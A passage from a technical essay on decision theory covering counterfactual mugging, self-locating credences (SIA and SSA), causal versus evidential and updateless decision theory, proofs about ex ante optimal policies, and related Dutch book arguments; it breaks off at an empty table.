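SIA and SSA would no longer agree if the number of requests depended on the coin. Suppose that after heads the predictor runs two copies and acts only on the first one's answer. If it asks for \$101 and offers a prize of \$100, paying loses 50 cents on average. Under SIA, the agent gives credence 1/3 each to being the first copy, being the second copy and being real. If she follows CDT, she refuses, since paying gains \$100 if she is the first copy, gains nothing if she is the second, and loses \$101 if she is real. An EDT agent with SIA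 credences counts the \$100 for both copies and pays. If the predictor asks for \$60 instead, paying gains \$20 on average, but a CDT agent with SSA credences refuses. She has credence 1/4 in being the first copy and 1/2 in being real, so she expects to lose \$5 by paying.

### Why the copy must see the same thing

Suppose that the simulation is slightly wrong, and the request reaches the copy in a different typeface. The environment then has two observations, as it did when the simulation in Newcomb's problem lacked the green light. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent pays when she sees the real typeface and $r$ the probability that she pays when she sees the other one. The ex ante expected utility becomes

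$$V_\pi(s_0)=5{,}000r-50p.$$

The best policy is now to pay the simulated request and refuse the real one, and it is worth \$5,000. CDT recommends this policy too, because an agent who sees the real typeface knows that paying will only cost her \$100. UDT does not recommend paying the real request either, because the agent's answer to it has no connection to the prize. The predictor consulted a copy that was answering a different request.

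A predictor that made this mistake would also be wrong about her, and after heads it would give \$10,000 to someone who would have refused the real request. To predict every policy correctly, it has to show the copy exactly what the real agent would see.

The agent may still pay if the simulation is usually but not always flawed. Suppose that a simulated request looks exactly like a real one with probability $g$, and otherwise has the wrong typeface. When she sees the right typeface, paying gains \$10,000 with weight $g/2$ and loses \$100 with weight $1/2$, so she should pay if $g$ is above 1/100.

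Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies of an agent, which have all the same observations, from decision-theoretic copies, which only act as she does in the relevant situations. Their model does not specify observations, so it treats both kinds alike. If the predictor's forecast always matched the agent's policy for the real request, the forecast would count as a copy in their model, regardless of typeface, and CDT with suitable self-locating beliefs would recommend paying. In Taylor's model, a copy must share the agent's observation as well as her policy.

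The copy also has to care about the real agent's money, as in Newcomb's problem. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) imagines a predictor that wants to know what an agent who values paperclips would do, and simulates one that reasons the same way but values staplers. If neither cares about the other's goals, a CDT agent has no reason to pay. When the real agent and the copy both want money, paying is better as long as the copy values a dollar for the real agent more than a cent for herself.

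### Not knowing that it is tails

Nesov asked whether to pay when one knows that the coin landed tails, but Taylor's agent pays because she does not know this, since she may be in the simulation. *Disentangling four motivations* points out that this supposition subtly violates the assumption that the predictor is honest, because the simulated copy is told that the coin landed tails when it actually landed heads. Nesov had specified that the predictor was absolutely trustworthy and did not twist words.

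If the predictor is honest even to simulations, an agent who is asked to pay must be real. She then knows that paying will cost her \$100 and bring her nothing, so a CDT agent refuses. If the predictor is honest only to real people and may tell a simulation anything, the agent cannot infer from its honesty that the coin landed tails, because she would first need to know that she was real.

Someone who thinks that Nesov's agent should refuse can therefore accept everything in the previous two sections. She would pay in Taylor's environment, where the coin may have landed heads, but refuse in Nesov's story, where it landed tails. The calculation gives her no reason to pay in Nesov's story.

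Others think uncertainty about being simulated is part of the problem. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that he couldn't know whether he was the copy, because a predictor whose copy differed from him in any way would not be the one described. Another wondered why a predictor with a perfect simulation would bother to ask the real person, and concluded that meeting one was strong evidence of being simulated. Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* treats the apparent conflict between updating and the updateless policy in counterfactual mugging as arising only because the agent has left out the possibility that she is in a simulation.

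Slepnev was more cautious when he fitted the problem to his game trees. The tree needs a decision node for the simulation. It then gives what he considered the right answer, but he noted that some people felt this raised confusing questions about the nature of observation. One is what the agent has observed when she "sees that the coin landed tails". Her information set also contains a node where it landed heads, so strictly she has observed only that someone told her it was tails.

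Her credence in tails stays at 1/2 however much she checks before answering. Suppose she asks to see the coin, and it shows tails. Her decision may depend on what she sees, so an accurate predictor must let the copy inspect a simulated coin that also shows tails. The same applies to a video of the toss or the word of a friend who watched it.

That follows from the setup, in which heads always leads to a simulation of the agent being asked to pay after tails, but it is hard to accept as an account of seeing a coin. Ordinary coins that land heads do not lead to such simulations, so we can find out how they landed by looking. Slepnev's own example was a coin decided by a mathematical fact that the player could check by a long calculation. He thought paying was probably right there too, but that his model lacked the detail to show it.

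### Paying anyway

UDT recommends paying even if the agent knows that the coin landed tails and no simulation exists. One argument is that an agent who expects such offers will want to become someone who accepts them. A commenter on Nesov's post worked on decision systems that remain stable when they modify themselves. He said that any agent that refused in such situations would rewrite itself to pay, and he saw little point in studying theories that recommend switching to a different one.

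The argument gives an agent a reason to become updateless before the deal, but Nesov's agent learns of the deal too late. *Disentangling four motivations* says that the argument gives no reason to pay to an agent who had no earlier opportunity to commit. An agent who did commit may have done so only after the predictor made its forecast. In that case, she would not pay if she became updateless on causal grounds, because her commitment could not have caused the forecast, but she might still pay if she did so on evidential grounds, because becoming updateless was evidence of what the predictor had forecast.

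She might also care about worlds other than her own. If she values the \$10,000 she would have received after heads, paying \$100 for it looks reasonable even after tails. An EDT agent who never had a chance to commit could pay for this reason, but an orthodox CDT agent would not, because her payment has no causal effects in the other world. Nesov's remark about the deterministic coin also makes this motive less natural, since the world she would be benefiting hardly exists.

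One commenter on Nesov's post proposed an everyday case with the same structure. A lottery with a \$10,000 prize has two tickets left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys you a ticket with \$100 of his own money, and it loses. Most people would probably feel that they owed Bob the \$100. Other commenters replied that you will keep dealing with Bob and may want similar favours from him again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize from someone who would not have repaid him, which is the condition that makes Nesov's problem difficult.

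*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then gives his probability that it is high. Bob does best by reporting his true belief, while Alice wants his probability to be as low as possible. Suppose the two cards are equally likely and Alice loses the square of Bob's probability, in dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high, so she will lose \$1 whenever her card is high, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every game.

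Hiding a low card is like paying the \$100. It costs Alice 25 cents when her card is low and saves her 75 cents when it is high. The game makes the policy of paying look less strange, because it only requires Bob to understand how Alice plays. For the same reason, Taylor's argument may not apply to the game. Unless Bob's reasoning includes a copy of Alice holding a low card, Alice knows that her low card is real, and she should show it according to CDT.

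In a symmetrical version of Nesov's problem, the agent who pays no longer seems merely unlucky. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks her for \$100, and it also gives her \$10,000 if she would have paid after the opposite result. An agent who always pays is certain to gain \$9,900, while one who always refuses gains nothing. The refuser can still answer that, whatever she would have done after heads, refusing after tails leaves her \$100 richer than paying would. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and people will probably find it as convincing here as they did there.

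### Refusing once the coin has landed

The case for refusing rests on the principle that an agent who knows exactly what each option will give her should take the one that gives her more. After tails, refusing leaves her with \$100 more than paying does. She can agree that it would have been good to be committed to paying, and that people who pay do better on average over both results, without taking either fact as a reason to pay now. One commenter on Nesov's post objected that the predictor rewards people for committing before the toss but asks for a payment after it. The earlier decision is worth \$4,950 and the later one costs \$100, so he saw no reason why the two should agree.

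Other commenters doubted that paying was a good policy even in advance. One imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", which gives \$10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability $q$ and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4{,}950(1-q)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000q$. Paying is better only if $q$ is below about 0.33.

Taylor's model can include No-mega as another predictor that simulates Omega's request. An agent who hears the request then has to consider that she may be in a simulation where refusing earns the prize, and the causal test has the same threshold of 0.33. Defenders of paying replied that the problem mentions only Omega, and that No-mega is still as unlikely after Omega appears as it was before. This reply is fair if one accepts the story as told. But someone who pays because she may be in a simulation still needs a reason to think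 that Omega is running it.

One commenter observed that the coin need not be random, because the expected gain is the same if the agent just doesn't know the result. Another added that the predictor must not use its knowledge of the coin to decide whether to offer the deal. If it offers the deal only when it knows that the coin will land tails, the \$10,000 is never available, and a policy of paying loses \$100 every time.

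The hardest question for defenders of paying is which earlier point of view should count. One of them proposed always doing what his past self would have committed to "given perfect knowledge", then noticed that perfect knowledge would include knowing that the coin would land tails. Another commenter said he would want to have committed to paying based on what he knew before the toss, but to refusing based on what he knew when asked. He thought it was more natural to use his present information.

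In Taylor's model, the modeller answers this question by choosing the start state. If the process starts before the toss, the ex ante optimal policy is to pay. If it starts after the coin has landed tails, the real request is the only decision, the expected utility is $-100p$, and both UDT and CDT recommend refusing. Nesov's story begins before the toss, which makes that start state seem natural, but his agent had not heard of the deal yet. *Embedded Agency* warns that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Nesov's agent did not foresee this one, so UDT tells her to follow the policy she would have chosen if she had known about the deal but not how the coin landed.

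## Why every optimal policy passes the causal test

In the absent-minded driver and in both forms of Newcomb's problem, the advantage of one act over another in the causal test equaled the slope of the ex ante utility. The same is true in every memoryless Cartesian environment, which is why Taylor's theorem holds. If a policy has the highest possible ex ante utility, the slope cannot be positive for any small change to the policy, so it passes the test.

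### Shifting a little probability

Let $\pi$ be any policy and $o$ an observation at which the agent sometimes does $b$. Let $\pi_\varepsilon$ be a policy that differs from $\pi$ only at $o$, where it moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from $b$ to another act $a$. We can calculate how much this changes the ex ante utility by introducing the new policy one round at a time.

Suppose the agent follows $\pi_\varepsilon$ in the first $n$ rounds and $\pi$ from then on, and let $W_n$ be her expected utility. (An agent without memory couldn't carry out this plan, since she doesn't know which round it is, but we only use it for the calculation.) Then $W_0$ is the expected utility of $\pi$, and $W_n$ approaches that of $\pi_\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows.

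Now compare $W_n$ with $W_{n-1}$. The agent acts in the same way under both plans until round $n$, so she is equally likely to reach any given state in that round, and under both plans she follows $\pi$ afterwards. The plans differ only in round $n$ itself, and only if the state $s$ shows $o$. Moving $\varepsilon$ from $b$ to $a$ in that state is worth $\varepsilon\,[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)]$, so

$$W_n-W_{n-1}=\varepsilon\sum_{s:\,m(s)=o}P_{\pi_\varepsilon}(\text{at } s \text{ in round } n)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)\big].$$

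The total change is the sum of these differences over all rounds. For each state, the probabilities of being there in round 1, round 2 and so on add up to the expected number of visits. Therefore

$$V_{\pi_\varepsilon}(s_0)-V_\pi(s_0)=\varepsilon\sum_{s:\,m(s)=o}F_{\pi_\varepsilon}(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)\big].$$

This equation is exact, even for large shifts. It combines the visit counts of the new policy with the values of the old one. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the new visit counts approach the old ones, so dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the slope:

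$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}V_{\pi_\varepsilon}(s_0)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\sum_{s:\,m(s)=o}F_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the score of $a$ in the causal test minus the score of $b$. Taylor derived the same slope by differentiating the recursive definition of $V_\pi$.

Now suppose that $\pi$ fails the causal test. Then at some observation the agent does an act $b$ with positive probability although another act $a$ has a higher score. The slope is positive, so moving a small enough part of that probability from $b$ to $a$ raises the ex ante utility. Therefore $\pi$ is not optimal.

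In the transparent-box problem with Demski's payoffs, let $a$ be taking one box on seeing a full one, and let $b$ be taking both. Subtracting the utilities directly gives the same result as the exact equation:

$$\begin{aligned}V(p+\varepsilon)-V(p)&=1{,}000\varepsilon-200p\,\varepsilon-100\varepsilon^2\\&=\varepsilon\,\big[1\cdot(1{,}000-100p)+(p+\varepsilon)\cdot(-100)\big].\end{aligned}$$

### Why the weights are visit counts

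The agent draws a new action from her policy at every visit to a state, so a small change to the policy slightly changes her action probabilities each time. The total effect is the sum of the effects in each state, weighted by the expected number of visits to that state. SIA credences are proportional to these expected numbers, which is why SIA is the rule that fits CDT.

The proof also shows why a CDT agent can safely treat her other instances as fixed. If the shift makes two instances change their acts in the same run, the joint effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. But the probability of this is of order $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible compared with $\varepsilon$ when the shift is small. In the transparent-box problem, the term $-100\varepsilon^2$ comes from runs in which the shift leads both the copy and the real agent to take one box.

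Piccione and Rubinstein proved their version of the theorem with polynomials. In a finite game tree, the probability of reaching a given ending includes one factor of the probability of $a$ for each time the player does $a$ on the way there. For example, the driver must continue twice to reach the motel, so if he continues with probability $p$, he gets there with probability $p^2$. The derivative of $p^2$ is $2p$, where the 2 is the number of times he continued. The derivative of the ex ante utility therefore already includes the number of visits.

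SSA gives a history with two visits no more weight than a history with one. So if the number of visits varies, the weighted sum is no longer the slope, and the causal test can reject an optimal policy, as it did for the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules, calling SIA credences "consistent" and SSA credences "Z-consistent". They had no firm view about which was right, but noted that the optimal plan fails their test if the driver's beliefs are only Z-consistent. A CDT agent who wants to agree with the ex ante policy therefore has a reason to use SIA, but this isn't evidence that SIA credences are correct.

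The slope depends on the visit counts themselves, so Taylor can leave the credences unnormalised. Dividing by the total only changes the unit from gain per run to gain per instance. The slope is zero at an observation that never occurs, because what the agent would do there makes no difference. Piccione and Rubinstein, who do normalise, apply their test only to information sets that the player has some chance of reaching.

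### Where the proof needs randomising

An agent who cannot randomise can only switch completely from one act to another, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=1$. The exact equation still gives the effect of the switch, but it uses the visit counts of the new policy, while the causal test uses those of the old one.

Suppose the driver always continues and is considering always leaving. Under his present policy he visits each exit once. Leaving loses 1 at the first exit, where he would give up the motel, and gains 3 at the second, so the causal test favours leaving by 2. But if he always leaves, he never reaches the second exit, so he doesn't get the gain of 3 and loses 1 by switching. Always continuing is his best deterministic policy, yet it fails the test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes the ex ante form of the causal calculation as a first-order approximation that can give unreasonable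 values for policies far from the current one. The paper covers games in general, but the deterministic driver is a good example because every change open to him is large.

Randomising is unnecessary if no history passes through the same observation twice. What the agent does at $o$ then has no effect on how often she sees $o$, so a complete switch leaves the visit count unchanged and is worth exactly what the causal test predicts. In counterfactual mugging, for example, every history contains one request, and paying passes the test even if the agent can only always pay or always refuse. Piccione and Rubinstein show that whenever a path can pass through an observation twice, some payoffs make randomising better than any deterministic plan. One way to do this is to reward only a path on which the player takes different actions at the same information set. Cooper and colleagues allow randomising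 for a similar reason, noting that their version of CDT works badly without it even in much simpler settings than theirs.

### Where it needs a finite expected length

The assumption that the expected number of rounds is finite makes the values and visit counts well defined. It also justifies introducing the new policy round by round, because the error in $W_n$ vanishes as $n$ grows. After $n$ rounds, the error is at most the probability that the process is still running, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst utilities, and this bound approaches zero.

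The last step of the proof also requires the visit counts to change continuously with the policy. If there are finitely many states, as in all the problems so far, the counts solve a set of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the action probabilities. Because the expected length is finite under every policy, the equations have exactly one solution, which changes smoothly with the policy.

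To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose the agent can either leave, which has utility 1, or wait, which returns her to the same state. Waiting forever has utility 0. If she leaves with any positive probability each time, she is certain to leave eventually, so her expected utility is 1. If that probability is zero, her expected utility is 0. The ex ante utility therefore jumps at zero and has no slope there.

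Continuity also guarantees that some policy reaches the highest ex ante utility and, by the theorem, that policy passes the causal test. An agent who can randomise therefore always has at least one CDT+SIA policy. This is not obvious from the test alone, since a driver who cannot randomise has no policy that passes it.

### The history of the result

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the theorem for finite game trees in 1997, as a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out. It is Proposition 3 of the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver. Taylor's version also covers states that can recur without a fixed limit, and she applied it to predictors.

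In 2010, Rachael Briggs proved a related result about betting. Suppose Beauty knows that she will bet in the same way at every waking, that her bets are no evidence about what she is betting on, and that they affect nothing except her winnings. Then CDT with SIA tells her to accept a bet exactly when

$$\sum_W P(W)\,N_W X_W>0,$$

where $N_W$ is the number of wakings in world $W$ and $X_W$ is the payoff from each bet there. The sum is her expected total winnings, so CDT with SIA recommends the same bets as she would want in advance. Briggs showed that an agent who bets like this is safe from a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and that EDT with SSA leads to the same bets.

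In bets of this kind, Beauty's choices do not affect how often she wakes, so her ex ante utility is linear in the probability that she accepts. Any policy that passes the causal test is therefore optimal, which is not true in general. This is why causal thirders always do best in the additive games that Conitzer studied.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham extended the causal test to games with several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), they describe an absent-minded driver who is trying to escape from a policeman. She escapes if she takes the first exit while he waits on the highway, or if she never leaves while he waits at the first exit. If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability $q$, her chance of escape is

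$$p^2q+(1-p)(1-q).$$

For any positive $q$, this curve has a minimum and rises on both sides of it, so one of the driver's deterministic policies is always better than randomising. But if she follows a deterministic policy, the policeman can wait in the right place, and she will want to switch to the other one. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which each player's whole policy is a best reply to the other's. If the players have to pass only the causal test, they can settle on $p\approx0.62$ and $q\approx0.45$. The policeman is then indifferent between the two places, and the slope of the driver's utility is zero. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. Such an equilibrium is not always attractive. Here the driver is at the bottom of her curve, so any other policy would give her a better chance against this policeman.

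The result in its most complete form is due to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), whose theorem Cooper and colleagues restate for problems with one observation. Instead of moving probability from one particular act to another, they consider mixing a little of "always do $a$" into the whole policy. The slope of the ex ante utility in this direction is

$$\sum_s F_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)\big].$$

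A policy is a CDT+SIA policy if and only if this slope is not positive for any act. If every act in use has the highest score, no act can score above the policy's average, so no slope is positive. Conversely, the average of the slopes, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, is always zero. If no slope is positive, every act in use must therefore have a slope of exactly zero, which means that no other act has a higher score.

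Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition is both necessary and sufficient for passing the test, whereas ex ante optimality is only sufficient. Their condition concerns only slopes, so a policy that passes may not be the best of those nearby and could even be the worst. Tewolde and colleagues express the same equivalence by identifying the CDT+SIA policies with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the ex ante utility. These points satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum under constraints, which here are that the action probabilities at each observation cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

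### Policy gradients

The slope formula also appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Policy-gradient methods estimate how the expected reward changes with the policy's parameters, then adjust the parameters to increase that reward. Their standard formula weights the value of each action by how often the agent visits the state where it takes that action. In a memoryless environment, states with the same observation share their action probabilities, so the formula adds their contributions, as the causal test does.

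In the earlier work on memoryless POMDPs that Taylor mentions, a learner typically approaches a locally optimal policy. If it follows the slope until no permitted change to its policy has a positive slope, it will have reached a policy that CDT with SIA would endorse, even if it has no beliefs about which state it is in.

Taylor's hope that a local condition would lead to efficient algorithms has partly come true. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 61 decision problems, including some in which a tester runs an AI system in simulations that the system cannot distinguish from real use. A commercial program that searches for the best policy overall finished only on small problems. Projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the slope and then returns to the nearest valid set of probabilities, could handle much larger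 ones. Regret matching was often orders of magnitude faster still. It keeps a running total of how much better each act would have scored than the policy in use, and chooses acts in proportion to the positive totals.

These faster methods search for policies that pass the causal test, but they aren't guaranteed to find the best one. They reached the optimal value wherever the paper's main table of results includes it. But the researchers also constructed a problem in which all of the methods settle on a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best. Their success on the benchmarks is encouraging for problems of those types, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of finding the optimum.

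### Why prefer the ex ante policy?

Taylor summed up UDT in these environments as CDT with SIA, plus some way to ensure that the policy is globally and not just locally optimal. The theorem shows that an agent who follows the best policy need not act against her causal judgment, but it does not show why she should care about ex ante utility. The proof starts with a policy that maximizes ex ante utility and derives that the agent will later approve of it, so someone who doubts that the earlier point of view has any authority can accept every step.

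Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior" and did not argue for it. A commenter on Taylor's post thought it needed an argument, because the causal test uses the credences of an agent who already expects to follow the policy being tested. An agent with a different policy has different credences, and her policy may also pass the test under them. After making the observation, she may even expect more utility than an agent with the ex ante optimal policy does.

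For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed where an agent cannot see it, and she then has to answer "left" or "right" to questions she cannot tell apart. If the coin lands heads, she gets 10 whatever she says, but each time she answers "right" she hears another question, up to a total of eight. If it lands tails, she hears two questions and gets 4 for answering "left" twice, 2 for answering "right" twice and nothing for giving different answers.

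| Policy | Ex ante utility | SIA credence in heads when asked | Utility expected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | 7 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Always "right" | 6 | 4/5 | 8.4 |

Both policies pass the causal test, since changing a single answer loses the prize after tails and makes no difference after heads. The agent who always says "right" expects more when she hears a question only because she hears so many questions in the runs where she is lucky. Her answers do not make heads more likely. "Left" is better if one counts runs, though "right" looks better if one averages over the occasions on which the agent is asked. The commenter thought this kind of disagreement reduced to the one about counterfactual mugging.

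Defending the ex ante policy because it has the highest ex ante utility would be circular, so the commenter offered other reasons, which he described only as "okay". One was that the policy is reflectively stable, meaning that an agent who follows it doesn't want to rewrite herself or hide evidence from her future self. As in counterfactual mugging, this reason is less persuasive to an agent who has already made her observation.

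Another reason is that if all possible worlds exist, or all branches of the quantum wavefunction do, it may seem parochial for an agent to favour the one she finds herself in. She would then weigh them all as she did at the start. But this argument won't persuade someone who believes in only one world, and someone who believes in many could still care more about her own.

The commenter also suggested that the ex ante policy makes sense if the idea of self-location is flawed. If there is no correct credence in being at one instance rather than another, we should disregard the figures of 6 and 8.4 in the table and use only the ex ante utilities. But the causal test also relies on self-locating credences, so accepting this would weaken Taylor's theorem as a reconciliation with CDT. The visit counts would still give the right slopes, but they would no longer describe what an agent should believe.

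Another reason was that UDT is simpler, since it needs no rule for self-locating credences. The commenter also thought that the ex ante approach would transfer better to problems in which the agent cannot randomise. The case of the deterministic driver supports this, since he can still rank his two plans while in the bar.

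## Coordination problems: policies that pass the causal test and are not optimal

Taylor's theorem guarantees that every optimal policy passes the causal test, but a policy can pass and still be much worse than the best one. Wei Dai gave an example in reply to Demski's 2019 post, using the absent-minded driver's road with different payoffs. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2.

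### The driver who expects to leave

If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his ex ante expected utility is

$$V_\pi(s_0)=(1-p)\cdot 1+p(1-p)\cdot 0+p^2\cdot 2=1-p+2p^2.$$

The best policy is to always continue, which is worth 2.

| State | $F_\pi(s)$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{continue})$ | $Q_\pi(s,\text{leave})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | $1$ | $2p$ | $1$ |
| Second exit | $p$ | $2$ | $0$ |

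Weighted by expected visits, the advantage of continuing is $(2p-1)+2p=4p-1$. Three policies therefore pass the causal test: $p=1$, where continuing is better; $p=0$, where leaving is better; and $p=1/4$, where the two acts tie. They are worth 2, 1 and 7/8 respectively. The policy $p=1/4$ is worse than every other policy.

A driver who expects to leave at every exit is certain that he is at the first one, because he would never reach the second. Leaving gives him 1. If he continues just this once, he arrives at the second exit, where he expects to leave and get nothing. He would have to continue twice to get 2, and a CDT agent does not assume that continuing now will make him continue later. Using SSA instead of SIA doesn't change his choice, since both rules make him certain that he is at the first exit.

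A bigger prize doesn't remove the bad policy either. If driving past both exits is worth $\lambda$, the advantage of continuing is $2\lambda p-1$, which is still $-1$ at $p=0$. But the driver prefers leaving only if he expects to continue with probability below $1/(2\lambda)$, and this threshold shrinks as the prize grows. It is 1/4 with Dai's payoffs and one in two million if the prize is a million.

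The same calculation shows which payoffs cause the problem. If the three outcomes are worth $a$, $b$ and $c$, in the order the driver could reach them, the ex ante utility is $a+(b-a)p+(c-b)p^2$. Always leaving passes the test if $a\ge b$, but is not optimal if $c>a$. In the original problem $a=0$ and $b=4$, so a driver who expected to leave would want to continue.

### A mistake or an equilibrium

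Dai thought this reasoning was obviously crazy. The driver knows the road and the payoffs, and he knows he will think the same way at the other exit, yet he settles for half of what he could get.

The usual reply is that the agent is in an ordinary equilibrium. Taylor compared her result to cooperative games, in which not every Nash equilibrium is optimal. Suppose two people in separate rooms win \$100 if they both press button 1, \$200 if they both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Someone who expects the other to press button 1 is right to press it too, even though they would win more if both pressed button 2.

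The comparison is less convincing for the driver, because he can work out the best policy alone, without guessing what a stranger will do. If he decides in the bar to drive past both exits, and remembers this, he will expect to continue at the other exit, and the causal test will then support continuing at this one. Only a driver who has no plan, or who expects to exit, risks following the bad policy.

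Still, the test itself gives him no reason to prefer one expectation to the other, so he needs another method for choosing among the policies that pass. Any method that reliably finds the best one has to compare policies by their ex ante utility, and that comparison would pick out the same policy without the causal test. A driver who already has the best policy can use the test to confirm that he has no reason to deviate, but he can't use it to find that policy. Dai's example therefore shows that CDT with SIA is not a substitute for UDT, even if a driver who is sure that he will leave next time makes no mistake by leaving now.

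### When the instances see different things

EDT with SSA avoids Dai's trap. Because both exits look the same to the driver, it treats his choice of $p$ as applying at both. He therefore maximises $1-p+2p^2$ and always continues.

Now suppose that an agent acts twice, first on seeing a red light and then on seeing a blue one, and cannot remember at the second light what she did at the first. She scores 1 if she chooses A both times, 2 if she chooses B both times, and 0 otherwise. If she chooses B with probability $p$ at red and $q$ at blue, her ex ante utility is

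$$V_\pi(s_0)=(1-p)(1-q)+2pq.$$

The advantage of B is $3q-1$ at red and $3p-1$ at blue. Always choosing A and always choosing B both pass the causal test. So does choosing B with probability 1/3 at each light, but that policy is worth only 2/3.

EDT with SSA also accepts "always A". When the agent sees red, she supposes that she changes her response to red and keeps her response to blue fixed. Each history contains exactly one red light, so no other choice changes with this one. If she chooses A at blue, she scores 1 by choosing A at red and 0 by choosing B. If both lights were red, her policy would be a single probability $p$ of choosing B, with expected score $1-2p+3p^2$, and EDT with SSA would recommend B. CDT with SIA would still accept "always A".

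*Imperfect-Recall Games* uses a game with the same payoffs to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. If the reward for choosing B twice rises from 2 to any larger number, "always A" still passes both tests and still scores 1.

Memory makes the suboptimal policy fragile but does not rule it out. Suppose the agent can see at the second light what she did at the first. The policy of choosing A at the first light, and A at the second whatever she did before, still passes the causal test, because she never finds herself having chosen B, and any act passes at an observation that never occurs. But if there is even a tiny chance that she will choose B by mistake at the first light, she should plan to follow it with B, and then she has a reason to choose B deliberately. Without memory, small mistakes make no difference, because she has reason to choose B only if she expects B at the other light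 with probability above 1/3. In problems with other players, memory can be harmful. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) constructs two-player games in which giving one player perfect recall reduces both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were.

### The theorem for EDT with SSA

Oesterheld proved a counterpart of Taylor's theorem for EDT with SSA. In any memoryless Cartesian environment, an ex ante optimal policy also passes the evidential test at every observation that can occur.

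To state the test, let $\pi_{o\to\alpha}$ be the policy that uses the action probabilities $\alpha$ on seeing $o$ and otherwise agrees with $\pi$. If $\#(o,h)$ is the number of times $o$ occurs in the history $h$, then under SSA an agent who sees $o$ expects

$$\sum_{h\ni o}\#(o,h)\cdot\frac{1}{\#(o,h)}\cdot\frac{P(h\mid\pi_{o\to\alpha})}{P(o\mid\pi_{o\to\alpha})}\,U(h),$$

where $P(o\mid\pi_{o\to\alpha})$ is the probability that she sees $o$ at least once. She passes the test if no other $\alpha$ would give a higher value.

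The proof has three steps. First, the number of occurrences cancels out, as it did for the absent-minded driver. Second, the denominator is the same for every $\alpha$, because what the agent does on seeing $o$ cannot affect whether she sees it at least once. Third, histories without $o$ are equally likely for every $\alpha$, so including them in the sum would add the same amount to every option. The test therefore ranks the options by the ex ante utility of $\pi_{o\to\alpha}$. If $\pi$ is optimal, no change at a single observation can improve on it.

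Unlike Taylor's proof, this one does not depend on small changes, so it also covers agents who cannot randomise. In the original problem, a driver who cannot randomise has no policy that passes the causal test, but the policy of never leaving passes the evidential test.

Dai asked whether there was any point in dividing each history among its instances and then adding the shares back together. Oesterheld answered that this step was needed only to make the rule a version of EDT, since people normally expect an EDT agent to have beliefs about where it is.

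A policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one, because if no change of any size at an observation raises the ex ante utility, then no small change does. Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which not every policy that passes the causal test passes the evidential one, and not every policy that passes both is optimal. At the first observation, the player chooses L, C or R. After L she faces the same observation again, and after R she faces a second observation, where she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 for L, R and X in that order, 1 for R followed by Y, and nothing for any other sequence.

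| Policy | Ex ante utility | CDT with SIA | EDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, and X at the second observation | 0 | Passes | Fails |
| R, and Y at the second observation | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| L or R with probability 1/2 each, and X at the second observation | 1.25 | Passes | Passes |

The first policy passes the causal test because no single change of act can produce the sequence L, R, X. It fails the evidential test because randomising at the first observation would produce that sequence a quarter of the time. The second policy passes both tests because the player can do better only by changing her responses to both observations.

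### Conitzer's Dutch book

Oesterheld's version of EDT assumes that the agent's choice at one observation tells her nothing about what she would do at another. This assumption prevented her from coordinating at the red and blue lights. It is also strange for an evidential theory, because if the colour has no bearing on the problem, choosing B at a red light is good evidence that she would choose B at a blue one.

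The assumption matters because of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock described one against halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, she is offered a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she takes them all, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. A halfer who follows CDT considers every bet fair, but a halfer who follows EDT refuses the waking bets because she expects to lose twice if the coin landed tails. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this difference to defend halving, arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem.

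That defence works only if all of Beauty's wakings look the same. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant in which she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, in rooms whose colours depend on two fair coins. The first coin makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Beauty can take two kinds of bet:

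1. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin selects grey.
2. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin selects the opposite colour.

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
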